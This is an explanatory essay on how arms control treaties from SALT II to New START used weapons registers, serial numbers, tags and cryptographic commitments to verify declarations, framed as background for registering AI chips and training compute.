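# Registers and Serial Numbers in Arms Control, and Their Use for AI Chips and Training Compute

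## What a weapons register is and what it can prove

A weapons register is a list of a state's weapons or weapon material and their locations, which the state keeps up to date and gives to its treaty partners or an international inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first register, a very simple one, in 1979. Later treaties on nuclear missiles, conventional arms and chemical weapons relied on fuller versions. Earlier in the 1970s, states without nuclear weapons were already declaring their nuclear material to international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Researchers have since asked whether states could keep similar lists of the specialised chips that train large AI models, and Baker (2023) reviewed the record of the nuclear agreements with that question in mind in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

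New START, a treaty that entered into force in February 2011, limited the long-range nuclear missiles and bombers of the United States and Russia. Each side gave the other a register, a database with the number, type and location of everything under the limits and a serial number for every missile and heavy bomber. The treaty's protocol gave inspectors at a base "the right to read the unique identifiers" on the missiles there, so they could look for a missile's number in the list for that base. A match confirmed one entry in the list. If the number was listed at another base, or not at all, the host had a discrepancy to explain. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, the prospect of such a check may deter a party from mixing uncounted missiles in with the declared ones.

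In all such arrangements, a declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds, where, and in what quantity. A register is a declaration that the party keeps current. The baseline is the first declaration once the other side has checked it, and both sides count later changes from there. Accountable items are the objects that a party must declare under the treaty. A unique identifier is a number or mark that distinguishes one accountable item from all others, and a serial number is the simplest kind.

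A register need not be public. Russia had the American list under New START, but American citizens could not see it. When the analyst Hans Kristensen asked for the data, an American official replied that all exchanges were classified, though some very general numbers might come out later. *Where is the New START data* (2011), a commentary that reports this reply, called the policy scandalous.

### Statements that can turn out false

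A weapons register makes a state's claims about its arsenal specific enough to check. The list alone proves nothing about what is in the silos, since a state can write down a false number. Before a declaration, a government may believe that its rival has more missiles than it admits, but almost nothing anyone could observe at a particular base would settle the matter. Once the rival declares 300 missiles and where each one is, it has committed itself to hundreds of smaller claims, such as that a particular missile is at a particular base and that no undeclared missiles are there. A visit to the base can show that such a claim is false.

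The detail also makes cheating harder to sustain. Missiles need maintenance, and crews need to train with them. Under START I, the predecessor of New START, the parties listed serial numbers for mobile missiles (missiles carried on trucks or trains). A Soviet commander who brought an unlisted missile into a declared base for repair risked a short-notice inspection while it was there. The alternative was to build or alter facilities that inspectors didn't know about. Woolf points out that this adds to the cost of a violation and may make the violator less confident that the hidden weapons would work.

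The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by comparison, led to declarations that could hardly be tested. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they agreed on no definition of a deployed warhead and no inspections. Each side declared whatever number it chose to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure. The limit applied only on the treaty's last day, so neither side could violate it earlier. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, defended the lack of verification by arguing that neither side had an interest in evading reductions it had already planned. That may well have been true, but it is an argument for doing without verification, and the declared numbers did little to support it.

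### Correctness and completeness

A register can be incorrect or incomplete. Let *D* be the items on the register and *H* the accountable items the state holds. The register is correct if every item in *D* is also in *H*, at the stated place and of the stated type. It is complete if every item in *H* is also in *D*. Suppose a state declares 40 missiles at four bases and hides another five in a warehouse. Inspectors who visit all four bases and read every serial number will find all 40 declared missiles. The register is correct, but it is incomplete because it omits the five in the warehouse.

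Inspectors can test a register's correctness by checking the items on it, which is a finite task, and a random sample is often enough. They can't test its completeness this way, because missing items are not on the list. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the example of a plant for destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors could watch the plant burn the whole declared stockpile as the treaty prescribed, and the state could still own chemical weapons that it had left out of its first declaration.

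Nuclear inspection has had the same gap. Baker found that the older international system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every case, he notes, someone discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon, but Iraq came close enough that governments then strengthened the system considerably. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest widely used version of each kind of nuclear verification. This is only partly reassuring, because there were few known attempts at serious violation, and the record leaves out any that nobody detected.

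Identifiers help a little in checking whether a register is complete. An unlisted missile found at a listed base is direct evidence that the register is incomplete, so inspections meant to check that the entries are correct sometimes reveal omissions too. These inspections cannot detect an unlisted missile that never comes near a listed base.

Inspectors can prove a register incomplete by finding one unlisted missile, but they cannot prove it complete, however many visits they make without finding one. Concern about hidden missiles can still fade over time. By 2010 the United States had counted Russian missiles for 15 years and, according to Woolf, was far less worried about hidden ones. Any that the Soviet Union had concealed before START I would by then have been ageing and probably short of maintenance. This is an inference from how missiles decay, and nobody had searched the country to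 confirm it. The inference would be weaker for a weapon that keeps well in storage.

### What the entries are tested against

Governments test a register against three kinds of evidence. On-site inspection is the most direct. Inspectors can count, measure, read numbers and go inside buildings, though usually only at places the host has agreed to open. States have found routine visits to declared sites the easiest to accept, because such visits imply no accusation and confine foreigners to known places. They have been more reluctant to accept inspections on demand, which one party can call for on suspicion. SIPRI put the chances of states accepting any such scheme in the foreseeable future at virtually nil. Six years later, START I did include visits to "suspect sites", but the reasons for SIPRI's pessimism remained. A state may refuse an inspection to hide a violation or to protect a legitimate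 secret, and the two refusals look the same from outside.

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, used to monitor another state from outside its territory. A government would run them with or without a treaty. They are valuable for checking a register because the owner of the weapons does not choose where they are pointed, so they can provide evidence of whether the register is complete. But they also miss a lot. Before START I, the United States estimated Soviet missile production by watching the factories from above. The sensors could not cover the factories at all hours, and analysts had trouble telling whether a vehicle had a missile inside. To address this, the two governments posted inspectors at the gates of plants that assembled mobile missiles.

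The remaining evidence comes from records and witnesses. Treaty partners notify each other when a missile leaves one facility and when it arrives at the next. Nuclear plants keep accounts of their nuclear material. People who worked on a programme sometimes talk about it. Baker lists human sources, the monitoring of purchases and tips from national intelligence agencies among the methods that reach beyond declared sites. The owner writes most of the paper records, so they are hardly independent, but to go unnoticed a false entry has to agree with all the other records and with any satellite photographs from the day of the supposed shipment.

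None of this is proof in the strict sense. Analysts combine the evidence, some of which stays ambiguous, and political leaders decide whether it amounts to a violation. In the 1970s American officials judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which was also meant to catch smaller breaches that called for a political response. The two standards were much the same when presented to the Senate, where Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unseen. A register helps a government make this kind of judgement, which depends on how large a hidden stock the government thinks it could tolerate.

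### From counting launchers to exchanging data

The first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), used no register and relied on satellites for verification. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and at first it objected to photography from orbit as no different in principle. It dropped the objection in 1963 without explaining why. SIPRI suggests that Soviet leaders had realized that such satellites would be useful to them too, and that American silence helped. No president publicly admitted to photographing Soviet territory from space until Jimmy Carter did in 1978.

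In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately conceal weapons from them. The agreements did not define the term. American officials feared that any method missing from a list would be open to interference, and the Soviet side, by American accounts, did not want to recognise US listening posts in third countries. Each side used its own technical means to count the other's launchers. Launchers were easier to count this way than missiles, because silos and missile submarines are large and hard to move out of sight, while a missile can be stored in a shed.

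SALT II, which Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, introduced the first exchanged list. The treaty limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Its text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also committed the parties to maintain "by category the agreed data base" on the numbers of those arms. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, was to keep the data base, and the parties were to use the Commission to notify each other at least twice a year of weapons they had dismantled or destroyed. The Soviet Union therefore had to state its own figures, whereas earlier it could leave the Americans to rely on their estimates.

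The data base was thin by later standards. It listed totals by category, without serial numbers, and inspectors could not check them on site. Instead, the parties tried to make the categories distinguishable from above. The Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, so that observers could see they were unable to carry out a bombing mission. The parties also counted every launcher in the Soviet missile fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk toward the total for multiple-warhead weapons, so the Americans did not have to tell one silo from another.

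Getting this far took more than six years of talks. Earle (1998), the last chief American negotiator, recalled in the oral history *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* that neither side trusted the other at all, so each dissected every proposal for months. The treaty never became binding. The United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Carter and then Reagan agreed to comply as long as Moscow did, and Brezhnev gave a similar assurance (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*).

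### Limits, bans and diversion

Registers serve three different purposes, and a gap in the list does different damage in each.

Most weapons registers help to verify a limit, so the other side adds up the entries and compares the total with a ceiling. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) capped the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy equipment of the NATO and Warsaw Pact states between the Atlantic and the Urals. START I (1991) limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons and required a data exchange on their numbers and locations, along with many kinds of inspection. Its first draft, in 1982, had 59 pages, and the version the negotiators initialled had over 600, according to the American ambassador's remarks at the last session, reported in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. New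 START (2010) simplified the inspections but extended serial numbers from mobile missiles to all the missiles and heavy bombers it covered. A register of this kind can tolerate small omissions, because where each side lawfully keeps hundreds of missiles, hiding three or four breaks the treaty but does not much change the military balance.

Under a ban, the register lists the weapons that must be destroyed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF, 1987) obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, it was the first treaty with a full and detailed exchange of data and reliable verification of the destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) applies the same idea worldwide,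 requiring members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under international inspection. Once destruction is complete, inspectors no longer have to distinguish permitted weapons from surplus ones, because any banned missile or shell is a violation. The ban's success then depends almost entirely on whether the first declaration was complete, because a state won't send undeclared weapons to be destroyed.

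The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to trace any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons may hold uranium and plutonium for power stations and research, and they declare all of it to the agency. Inspectors use this register to check that what a plant had, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what they measure there now. A large stock is lawful because the treaty neither limits these materials nor requires states to eliminate them. But a shortfall of even a few kilograms of plutonium is serious, since one bomb requires roughly that much.

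## Choosing what to declare and checking the first declaration

Before two governments can exchange registers, they have to agree on a unit of account, the kind of object that counts as one entry. For a nuclear arsenal, the unit could be the warhead, the missile or bomber that carries it, the silo or submarine tube that holds the missile, or the plutonium and uranium inside the warhead. From SALT I to New START, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators based their limits on launchers, missiles and bombers, and never limited warheads in storage.

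Fetter's 1999 proposal, *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials*, gives the reasons. Missiles and bombers are much easier to count than warheads and far harder to hide. They typically cost ten times as much to produce and maintain as the warheads they carry, and their number is a better guide to what an arsenal can do. Foreign estimates of warhead numbers were poor. In 1992 a CIA official testified that Russia had 30,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000". The Russian minister of atomic energy later said that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986, which cast doubt even on that wide range.

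The drawback is that a warhead drops out of the count when technicians take it off a missile and put it in storage. Under START II, a 1993 treaty that never entered into force, the United States could have kept 3,500 deployed warheads. It planned to store over 5,000 more, along with the nuclear components for another 5,000. Russian officials worried that the United States could redeploy the stored warheads, a danger arms controllers call breakout.

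### What New START counted

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), both sides had made the required reductions by February 2018.

Under New START, a missile was deployed if it sat in a working launcher. If a crew lifted it out for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed. The missile then no longer counted toward the limit of 700, but the silo still counted toward the limit of 800. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, explains these rules. The limit of 800 was meant to limit breakout, since a state with hundreds of empty silos could refill them quickly.

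For missiles, the parties counted reentry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, even if the warhead was conventional. START I had instead assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of what an individual missile actually carried.

Bombers needed a separate counting rule because neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons aboard them, so counting the weapons aboard would have given zero. The parties agreed to count each deployed bomber as one warhead. The American analysis defended this discount on the grounds that bombers are slow and poorly suited to a surprise first strike, and so tend to stabilise a crisis.

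To see the effect of these rules, suppose a state has 100 silo-based missiles, each carrying one warhead but able to carry three. It also has ten empty silos, 20 spare missiles in a depot, and 20 bombers, with 12 weapons for each bomber stored in a bunker near the runway. Another bunker holds 200 spare warheads for the silo-based missiles, and an army depot holds 60 warheads for short-range weapons.

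| Holding | Deployed missiles and bombers | Launchers and bombers | Warheads counted | Warheads owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles in silos | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 empty silos | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 spare missiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 bombers and their weapons | 20 | 20 | 20 | 240 |
| Spare missile warheads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Short-range warheads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 130 | 120 | 600 |

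The state can declare 120 warheads while owning 600 without breaking any rule. It could load spare warheads onto the silo missiles within weeks, raising the number there from 100 to 300. If START I had counted the missile type as three warheads, those 100 missiles would already have counted as 300. The older rule came closer to measuring what a force could carry, while the newer one came closer to measuring what it was carrying on the day of the count.

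A rule like this suits the countries that negotiated it but may fit others badly. In *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament*, Patton, Podvig and Schell (2013) filled in model New START reports for all five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated that China had about 240 warheads in 2012, and about 60 of its missiles would have qualified as deployed. But China was widely believed to store its warheads away from its missiles in peacetime, so it would have reported zero deployed warheads.

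### How definitions settle disputes

Most of the work in writing a counting rule goes into definitions. The New START negotiators listed the kinds of weapon the treaty covered and defined each one, including when a new one began to count, but they never defined the treaty's subject, "strategic offensive arms". A missile began to count when it first left the factory, a silo when workers had installed and closed its door, and a bomber when its airframe first left its assembly building. For missiles that travel in pieces, the first stage counted as the missile, so that a state could not claim its spare missiles were only parts.

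Some definitions depend on facts that outsiders cannot easily establish. New START covered land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Published estimates of the range of China's DF-4 missile ran from 4,500 to 7,000 kilometres. Patton and colleagues assumed that its range was toward the lower end and left it out of their model report. A treaty partner with a higher estimate would have wanted it included.

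The problem was larger for the CFE Treaty of 1990, because European armies owned tens of thousands of vehicles of many designs. The treaty limited five categories of equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its negotiators defined them by features that an inspector could measure or look up. A battle tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a gun of at least 75 millimetres in a fully rotating mount. Artillery began at a calibre of 100 millimetres, so a 120-millimetre mortar counted and an 82-millimetre one did not. Governments could therefore agree on whether to list a vehicle even if they disagreed about its purpose.

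Weight and calibre did not settle every dispute. Around the time the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union reassigned three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops and argued that their tanks and guns were now outside the treaty. Everyone agreed on what the equipment was, but not on whether it mattered which service owned it. The United States delayed ratification until the Soviet Union agreed, in June 1991, to treat the equipment as subject to the limits.

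A definition can also go out of date. According to the Congressional Research Service, two senior American officials told the Senate in 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic weapons that would not count under New START. They also complained that Russia was expanding its stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which had never counted. A register can thus be correct and complete under the treaty's terms while the forces outside it grow.

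### The fields of a declaration

Under New START, each side sent the other a full report every six months. Patton and colleagues describe its nine sections, which covered the totals, the bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, the deployed warheads, the non-deployed weapons, the space launch sites, the technical data and the information inspectors needed for their visits. Apart from the serial number, only a handful of fields were useful for any one missile.

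The type came first, since two missiles at the same base might be different models with different dimensions. Launch canisters, the tubes in which some missiles travel, had to be distinguishable from those of other types, so an inspector could tell which entry a closed canister was supposed to match.

Location meant the name of the base and its coordinates, which the parties rounded to the nearest minute if facilities could still be told apart. A minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres, which is precise enough to identify a base but not a building. In their model reports, Patton and colleagues gave more exact coordinates for every site they could find on open satellite images, to show that most of this information was already public.

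The status field said whether a weapon was deployed or non-deployed, which determined which ceilings applied. It also let the register cover weapons that no ceiling limited. The 20 spare missiles in the invented force count toward no ceiling, but the state would still have to report them and their locations. The other side could see how many missiles were available to fill the empty silos. It would learn nothing about the 200 spare warheads, because the report had no field for warheads in storage.

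The remaining fields listed technical characteristics, which for missiles were mainly measurements. For bombers, the parties listed the features that distinguished a nuclear-armed aircraft from a conventional one of the same type, and these differences had to be visible to satellites or inspectors.

Each side had the right to publish its own data. The United States released edited versions of three of its first four reports, which partly addressed the complaints about secrecy in 2011. The treaty required the United States to leave out coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams, and American officials also removed the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base.

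### The INF baseline of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out the fullest early check of a first declaration under the INF Treaty, when they opened their missile bases to each other's inspectors for the first time.

The parties exchanged their data in a *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*, signed with the treaty, which described their forces as of 1 November 1987. It listed 689 American and 826 Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and 178 American and 926 Soviet shorter-range missiles. After the totals, it listed each site separately. The entry for Rechitsa, a base for SS-20 missiles in Byelorussia, gave coordinates to the second and listed six missiles, six launchers, six launch canisters and six fixed structures for the launchers. At Greenham Common in England, the United States declared 101 cruise missiles, including five spares,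 and 29 launchers.

In May 1988, before any inspector had travelled, the two governments exchanged notes making the first corrections to the memorandum. The notes reduced the number of launchers listed at the American base at Wueschheim in West Germany from 31 to 21. They also corrected the coordinates of several factories and the length given for one stage of the Soviet SS-23 missile. These look like clerical mistakes, but an inspector who arrived at Wueschheim with the old figure would have found ten launchers missing, and the governments would have had to work out whether this was a typing error or a violation.

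When the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, each side provided an updated list. The United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers at 31 sites. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers at 130 sites. The two lists came to 7,771 items, including support equipment and structures.

Inspectors had from 1 July to 29 August to check them. According to *First American Inspections*, part of a history of the American inspection agency, each team had at most ten members. Washington gave Moscow 16 hours' notice of a team's arrival, but the team leader named the site only after landing. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. They could not know in advance which base to prepare, and nine hours left little time to move missiles out of it.

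The first American team, under Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, chose Rechitsa. The base commander briefed the inspectors for about an hour with a diagram of the site and the exact number of items there that day. They then inspected the whole base in about eight of the 24 hours the treaty allowed. Both sides signed a report that recorded the inspectors' counts without a judgement on compliance.

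The technical data needed a separate check. Inspectors could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold an item on the list, so a state could have kept them out of crates that held a missile by overstating the missile's length. Each government therefore sent one team to weigh and measure the other's weapons. The Americans visited six Soviet sites and picked at random one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment of each kind. In nearly every case the hosts had to offer at least eight to twelve examples, which made it harder to present a doctored one. Later teams used these measurements as their standard.

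By the end of August, American teams had made 114 inspections covering 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. At the remaining site, the Votkinsk missile assembly plant, inspectors had set up a permanent watch at the gate. Soviet teams had made 31 inspections on the American side. Together, the two countries' teams observed 7,681 listed items, 90 fewer than the June lists contained. Some of the gap may exist because the Soviet Union began destroying missiles in July and Votkinsk had no baseline count.

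The inspectors went only to places on the lists, so the baseline inspections mainly tested the lists' correctness. A year later the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that each side had alleged about half a dozen minor violations. The American secretary of state told Congress that the Soviets had resolved the problems and that there had been no violations. Most of the allegations concerned a single training missile or launcher that its owner had apparently lost track of in a huge arsenal. Spy satellites spotted these items after an unusually thorough check of the declared sites.

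### Proposals to declare warheads

This kind of check suits large missiles at known bases much better than it suits warheads, and governments have been slow even to exchange warhead totals. In June 1995 the United States proposed that it and Russia tell each other, in confidence, how many nuclear weapons they had and how many they had dismantled each year since 1980. They would also exchange figures for their plutonium and weapons-grade uranium, including annual production since 1970. A Russian deputy minister reportedly rejected the proposal as "too comprehensive".

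In a scheme that Fetter considered modest, each side would declare the location, type and serial number of every warhead. The location would be the launcher for a deployed warhead and the storage facility for a stored one. The two governments would also list the plutonium and uranium components from dismantled warheads, because a state could use these to build new ones. They would inventory bulk material by weight at each plant.

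A warhead list is harder to check than a missile list, partly because an inspector cannot tell by looking whether a sealed container holds a warhead or a dummy. Fetter suggested measuring agreed features such as mass, heat and radiation with an automated system that would show only a yes or no result, so that inspectors learned nothing about the design. Even a perfect test would not find hidden warheads, and *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) offers no sure way to detect warheads kept wholly outside the inspected sites.

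A full register of warheads and their locations is also dangerous to its owner, because it would help an enemy planning to destroy them. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) noted that most states remained reluctant to make baseline declarations of their warheads.

### Committing to a list without showing it

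This problem was acute in talks between the United States and North Korea. American plans called for North Korea to declare all its nuclear weapons, materials and sites at the outset. That would have given the United States a target list before North Korea received anything in return, and North Korea could not have taken the list back if the talks collapsed. In 2019 Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a way for a state to fix the contents of its declaration at the start and reveal them later, site by site.

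The method relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and a small change to the text gives a very different string. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same string.

To commit, the state writes a record for each site and adds a secret random number to it. Without that number, the other side could guess at likely entries, such as "six missiles at this base", hash each guess and look for a match. The state then hashes the records and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four sites and a hash function *H*, this gives

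*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), and *R* = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄),

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the individual records. The state publishes only *R*, which would fit on a slip of paper.

Suppose the state later agrees to an inspection of site 4. It gives the inspectors the record for that site with its random number, along with *h*₃ and *h*₁₂. The inspectors hash the record to get *h*₄, combine it with *h*₃ to get *h*₃₄, then combine that with *h*₁₂. If the result equals *R*, the record was in the original declaration and nobody has altered it since. The inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites. A record can also have an inner part with its own hash, so the state could first reveal that a site is a storage depot and give the number of warheads there only shortly before the visit.

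The last step is an ordinary inspection, in which the team goes to site 4, counts what is there and compares it with the record, much as Kelley's team did at Rechitsa. As more sites pass, the other side gains confidence in the entries it has not yet seen. It gains more if the inspectors pick the sites at random, because a host that chooses the order can begin with places that foreign intelligence already knows about.

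Philippe and colleagues also included a way to ask about a suspicious place. They laid a grid over North Korea with points one arcminute apart, giving 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, and assigned each point its own record. Most records would be marked as having no site, since they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If American analysts suspected a particular valley, they would send its coordinates, and North Korea would open that one record. A declared site could wait for a later inspection, but if the record showed no site, inspectors would have to go there to check that no banned activity was taking place.

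A cheating state that handed over an ordinary list in instalments could write each instalment after learning what the other side had already discovered. With the escrow, it has to choose its omissions before the first inspection, and it cannot add a site once someone finds it.

Matching hashes do not show that a declaration is true, because a state can commit to a false list as easily as to a true one. The grid helps only with places that someone already suspects. The commitment also describes only one moment, so a state could move missiles from site to site unless it agreed to a freeze and satellites monitored traffic. If the talks fail, the scheme cannot force a government to open the remaining records, which was its attraction for North Korea.

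The cryptography has weak points too, though they seem manageable. If a state could find two declarations with the same hash, it could commit to one and later present the other. Brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash, far beyond any computer, but researchers have found shortcuts for older hash functions. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the commitment is secure as long as one of them is. Each government could then insist on including one it trusts.

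The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state with no treaty partner could promise to limit its deployed silo missiles. The state would commit to a protected declaration, let a public random number generator select silos, and show satellites that those silos were empty. This method suits silos because satellites can see inside them when the lids are open.

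*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "passport" for every warhead. Each time a warhead was moved or dismantled, its owner would add a new cryptographic commitment tied to the previous one, so that the owner could not rewrite the history afterwards. The owner would also prove mathematically that the change obeyed the treaty's rules, without revealing what the change was. The group behind the idea showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

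All this depends on the data the owner enters, which would come from the inventory systems that the American and Russian governments already run for their own use. Perry argues that both have strong reasons to keep these accurate, because a lost warhead is dangerous and a second, false database would be hard to keep consistent with what foreign intelligence can see. This is a fair reason to expect few careless errors and little large-scale fabrication, but it is less reassuring about a government that keeps accurate records of all its warheads and leaves a few dozen out of the copy it uses for the treaty.

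## Giving each weapon an identity: serial numbers, tags and seals

An inspector who finds six missiles at a base listed with six has confirmed the count, but she cannot tell whether another team counted some of the same missiles at a different base a month earlier. To check, she needs a mark on each missile that matches an entry in the register. START I required such marks only on mobile intercontinental missiles, which satellites could not count as reliably as silos and submarine tubes.

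### Numbers the owner applies

The US State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* reproduces the treaty annex that sets out the rules. The identifier was "a non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applied with its own technology. The Americans therefore supplied nothing for a Soviet missile, whose factory number served as its treaty number.

Many mobile missiles stayed inside launch canisters throughout their service. If a missile already existed when the treaty was signed, its owner put a serial number only on the canister. A missile that left the factory later had one number on its canister and another on its first stage, and the owner had to report which two numbers belonged together. Neither number could be changed afterwards.

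Each side sent its numbers to the other in formal notifications. Before a new missile left a factory with foreign monitors at the gate, the host told the monitors the missile's number. Inspectors could later read the number when they checked the baseline or an update to it, after an exercise that had dispersed the launchers, and when the host destroyed the missile. The host's escort chose where they stood to read it. If the number was out of sight, the host had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface. But inspectors could read the number on the first stage only if it was visible with the canister closed, or if the host took the missile out to destroy it. For most of a missile's life, they probably read the number on the canister and relied on the host's word for what was inside.

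New START extended identifiers to every missile and heavy bomber it covered. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the owner had to notify the other side within five days of a missile becoming non-deployed. The identifiers let the other side follow a particular missile through such changes.

The owner still decided how to apply the numbers and how large to make them, as long as inspectors could read them from the place the escort chose. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. Nobody could read the number on a missile in a silo without pulling the missile out, so the host displayed a copy of the number on or near the silo. This was cheap and hardly disturbed the base, but it meant the inspector was reading the host's statement about which missile was inside.

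### Turning a limit into a ban

A tag is a device or feature, hard to copy or move, that ties an identity to one object. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, explained why a treaty might need tags. Under a ban, a single photograph of a missile is evidence of a violation, but if a treaty permits 1,000 missiles, the one in the photograph may be among those allowed.

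Inspections have the same problem. Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. Some missiles may have moved between visits, so the inspectors can't add these figures up or tell whether the total ever exceeded the limit. They could inspect every site at once, but this would take many inspectors and reveal the location of every missile at the same moment.

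Fetter and Garwin proposed making exactly one tag for each weapon the treaty permitted and attaching it to that weapon. This would turn the limit on missiles into a ban on untagged missiles. A single untagged missile, found anywhere, would be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not need to know how many others there were or where they were. Fetter and Garwin also expected this evidence to carry more political weight than a count, because people tend to question the information behind a count that comes out too high.

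Suppose a treaty permits 1,000 missiles, all tagged, and the owner has another 100 without tags. If the extra missiles are mixed in with the rest, each missile that inspectors see has a 1,000 in 1,100 chance of being a lawful one. If they see 20 at random, the chance that at least one is untagged is

1 − (1000/1100)²⁰ ≈ 0.85.

Without tags, the same 20 sightings would reveal nothing about the total.

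The calculation assumes that the hidden missiles are as likely to be seen as the others. If the owner keeps all 100 in a tunnel that inspectors never visit, every missile the inspectors see is one of the permitted 1,000, and the chance of detection is zero even if they check all 1,000. If ten of the 100 are at the inspected bases and the other 90 stay in the tunnel, the chance is 1 − (1000/1010)²⁰, or about 18%.

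Fetter and Garwin accepted that tags could not reveal a hidden stockpile, but tags, like START I's serial numbers, would make one harder to maintain. The untagged weapons would also have to be handled differently at all times, so more people would know about the violation and one of them might reveal it.

For mobile missiles, they imagined letting inspectors search part of an agreed deployment area. Suppose 100 untagged missiles are in the area, each visit covers 1% of it, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each missile in the part they search. Each untagged missile then has a 0.2% chance of being found per visit. With four visits a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.998⁸⁰⁰, or about 80%, regardless of how many permitted missiles there are.

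Fetter and Garwin doubted, however, that an inspector would ever find an untagged missile. A government that knew one was at the base would find an excuse to delay or refuse the visit. The other side would then have to act on the refusal, or on signs that trucks had left in a hurry, which are much more ambiguous evidence than an untagged missile. Tags could even make it harder to act, because the world might come to accept only an untagged missile as proof. Fetter and Garwin still thought tags worthwhile, because they would discourage cheating and help an honest government answer false accusations.

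Tags also cannot make up for a vague definition of what is limited. Fetter and Garwin considered a limit on soldiers in which each soldier's tag would be an identity card with a thumbprint. If inspectors met an armed man in uniform without a card, his government could say that he was a police officer or a customs agent. Tags would not have helped with the three Soviet divisions that became coastal defence troops, either.

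### Copied and borrowed numbers

A painted serial number is not a reliable tag, because the owner can paint the same number on more than one tank. In a second chapter, *Tags* (1990), written during the talks on conventional forces in Europe, Fetter and Garwin estimated how much this matters.

They imagined 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 sites. The owner adds 2,000 more with copied numbers and never keeps a copy at the same site as the original. Each week inspectors visit two sites and read about 40 numbers at each, of which on average 36 are on lawful tanks and four on illegal ones. They discover the fraud only if they read a copied number at one site and the original at the other. The chance of this is roughly 72 × 4/20,000, or 1.4% a week, which adds up to about 50% over a year. If the tanks had tags that nobody could copy, reading 40 of them at one site would expose the violation with a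 probability of 1 − (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 98%.

Plain serial numbers are more useful than this example suggests if the register lists a location for each one, as New START's did. An inspector who reads a copied number at the wrong base will see that it doesn't match the register. To avoid this, the cheater would have to keep the copy at the same base as the original and let inspectors see only one of the two. That would be risky at a small base where inspectors can look into every large building, but much less risky in a forest.

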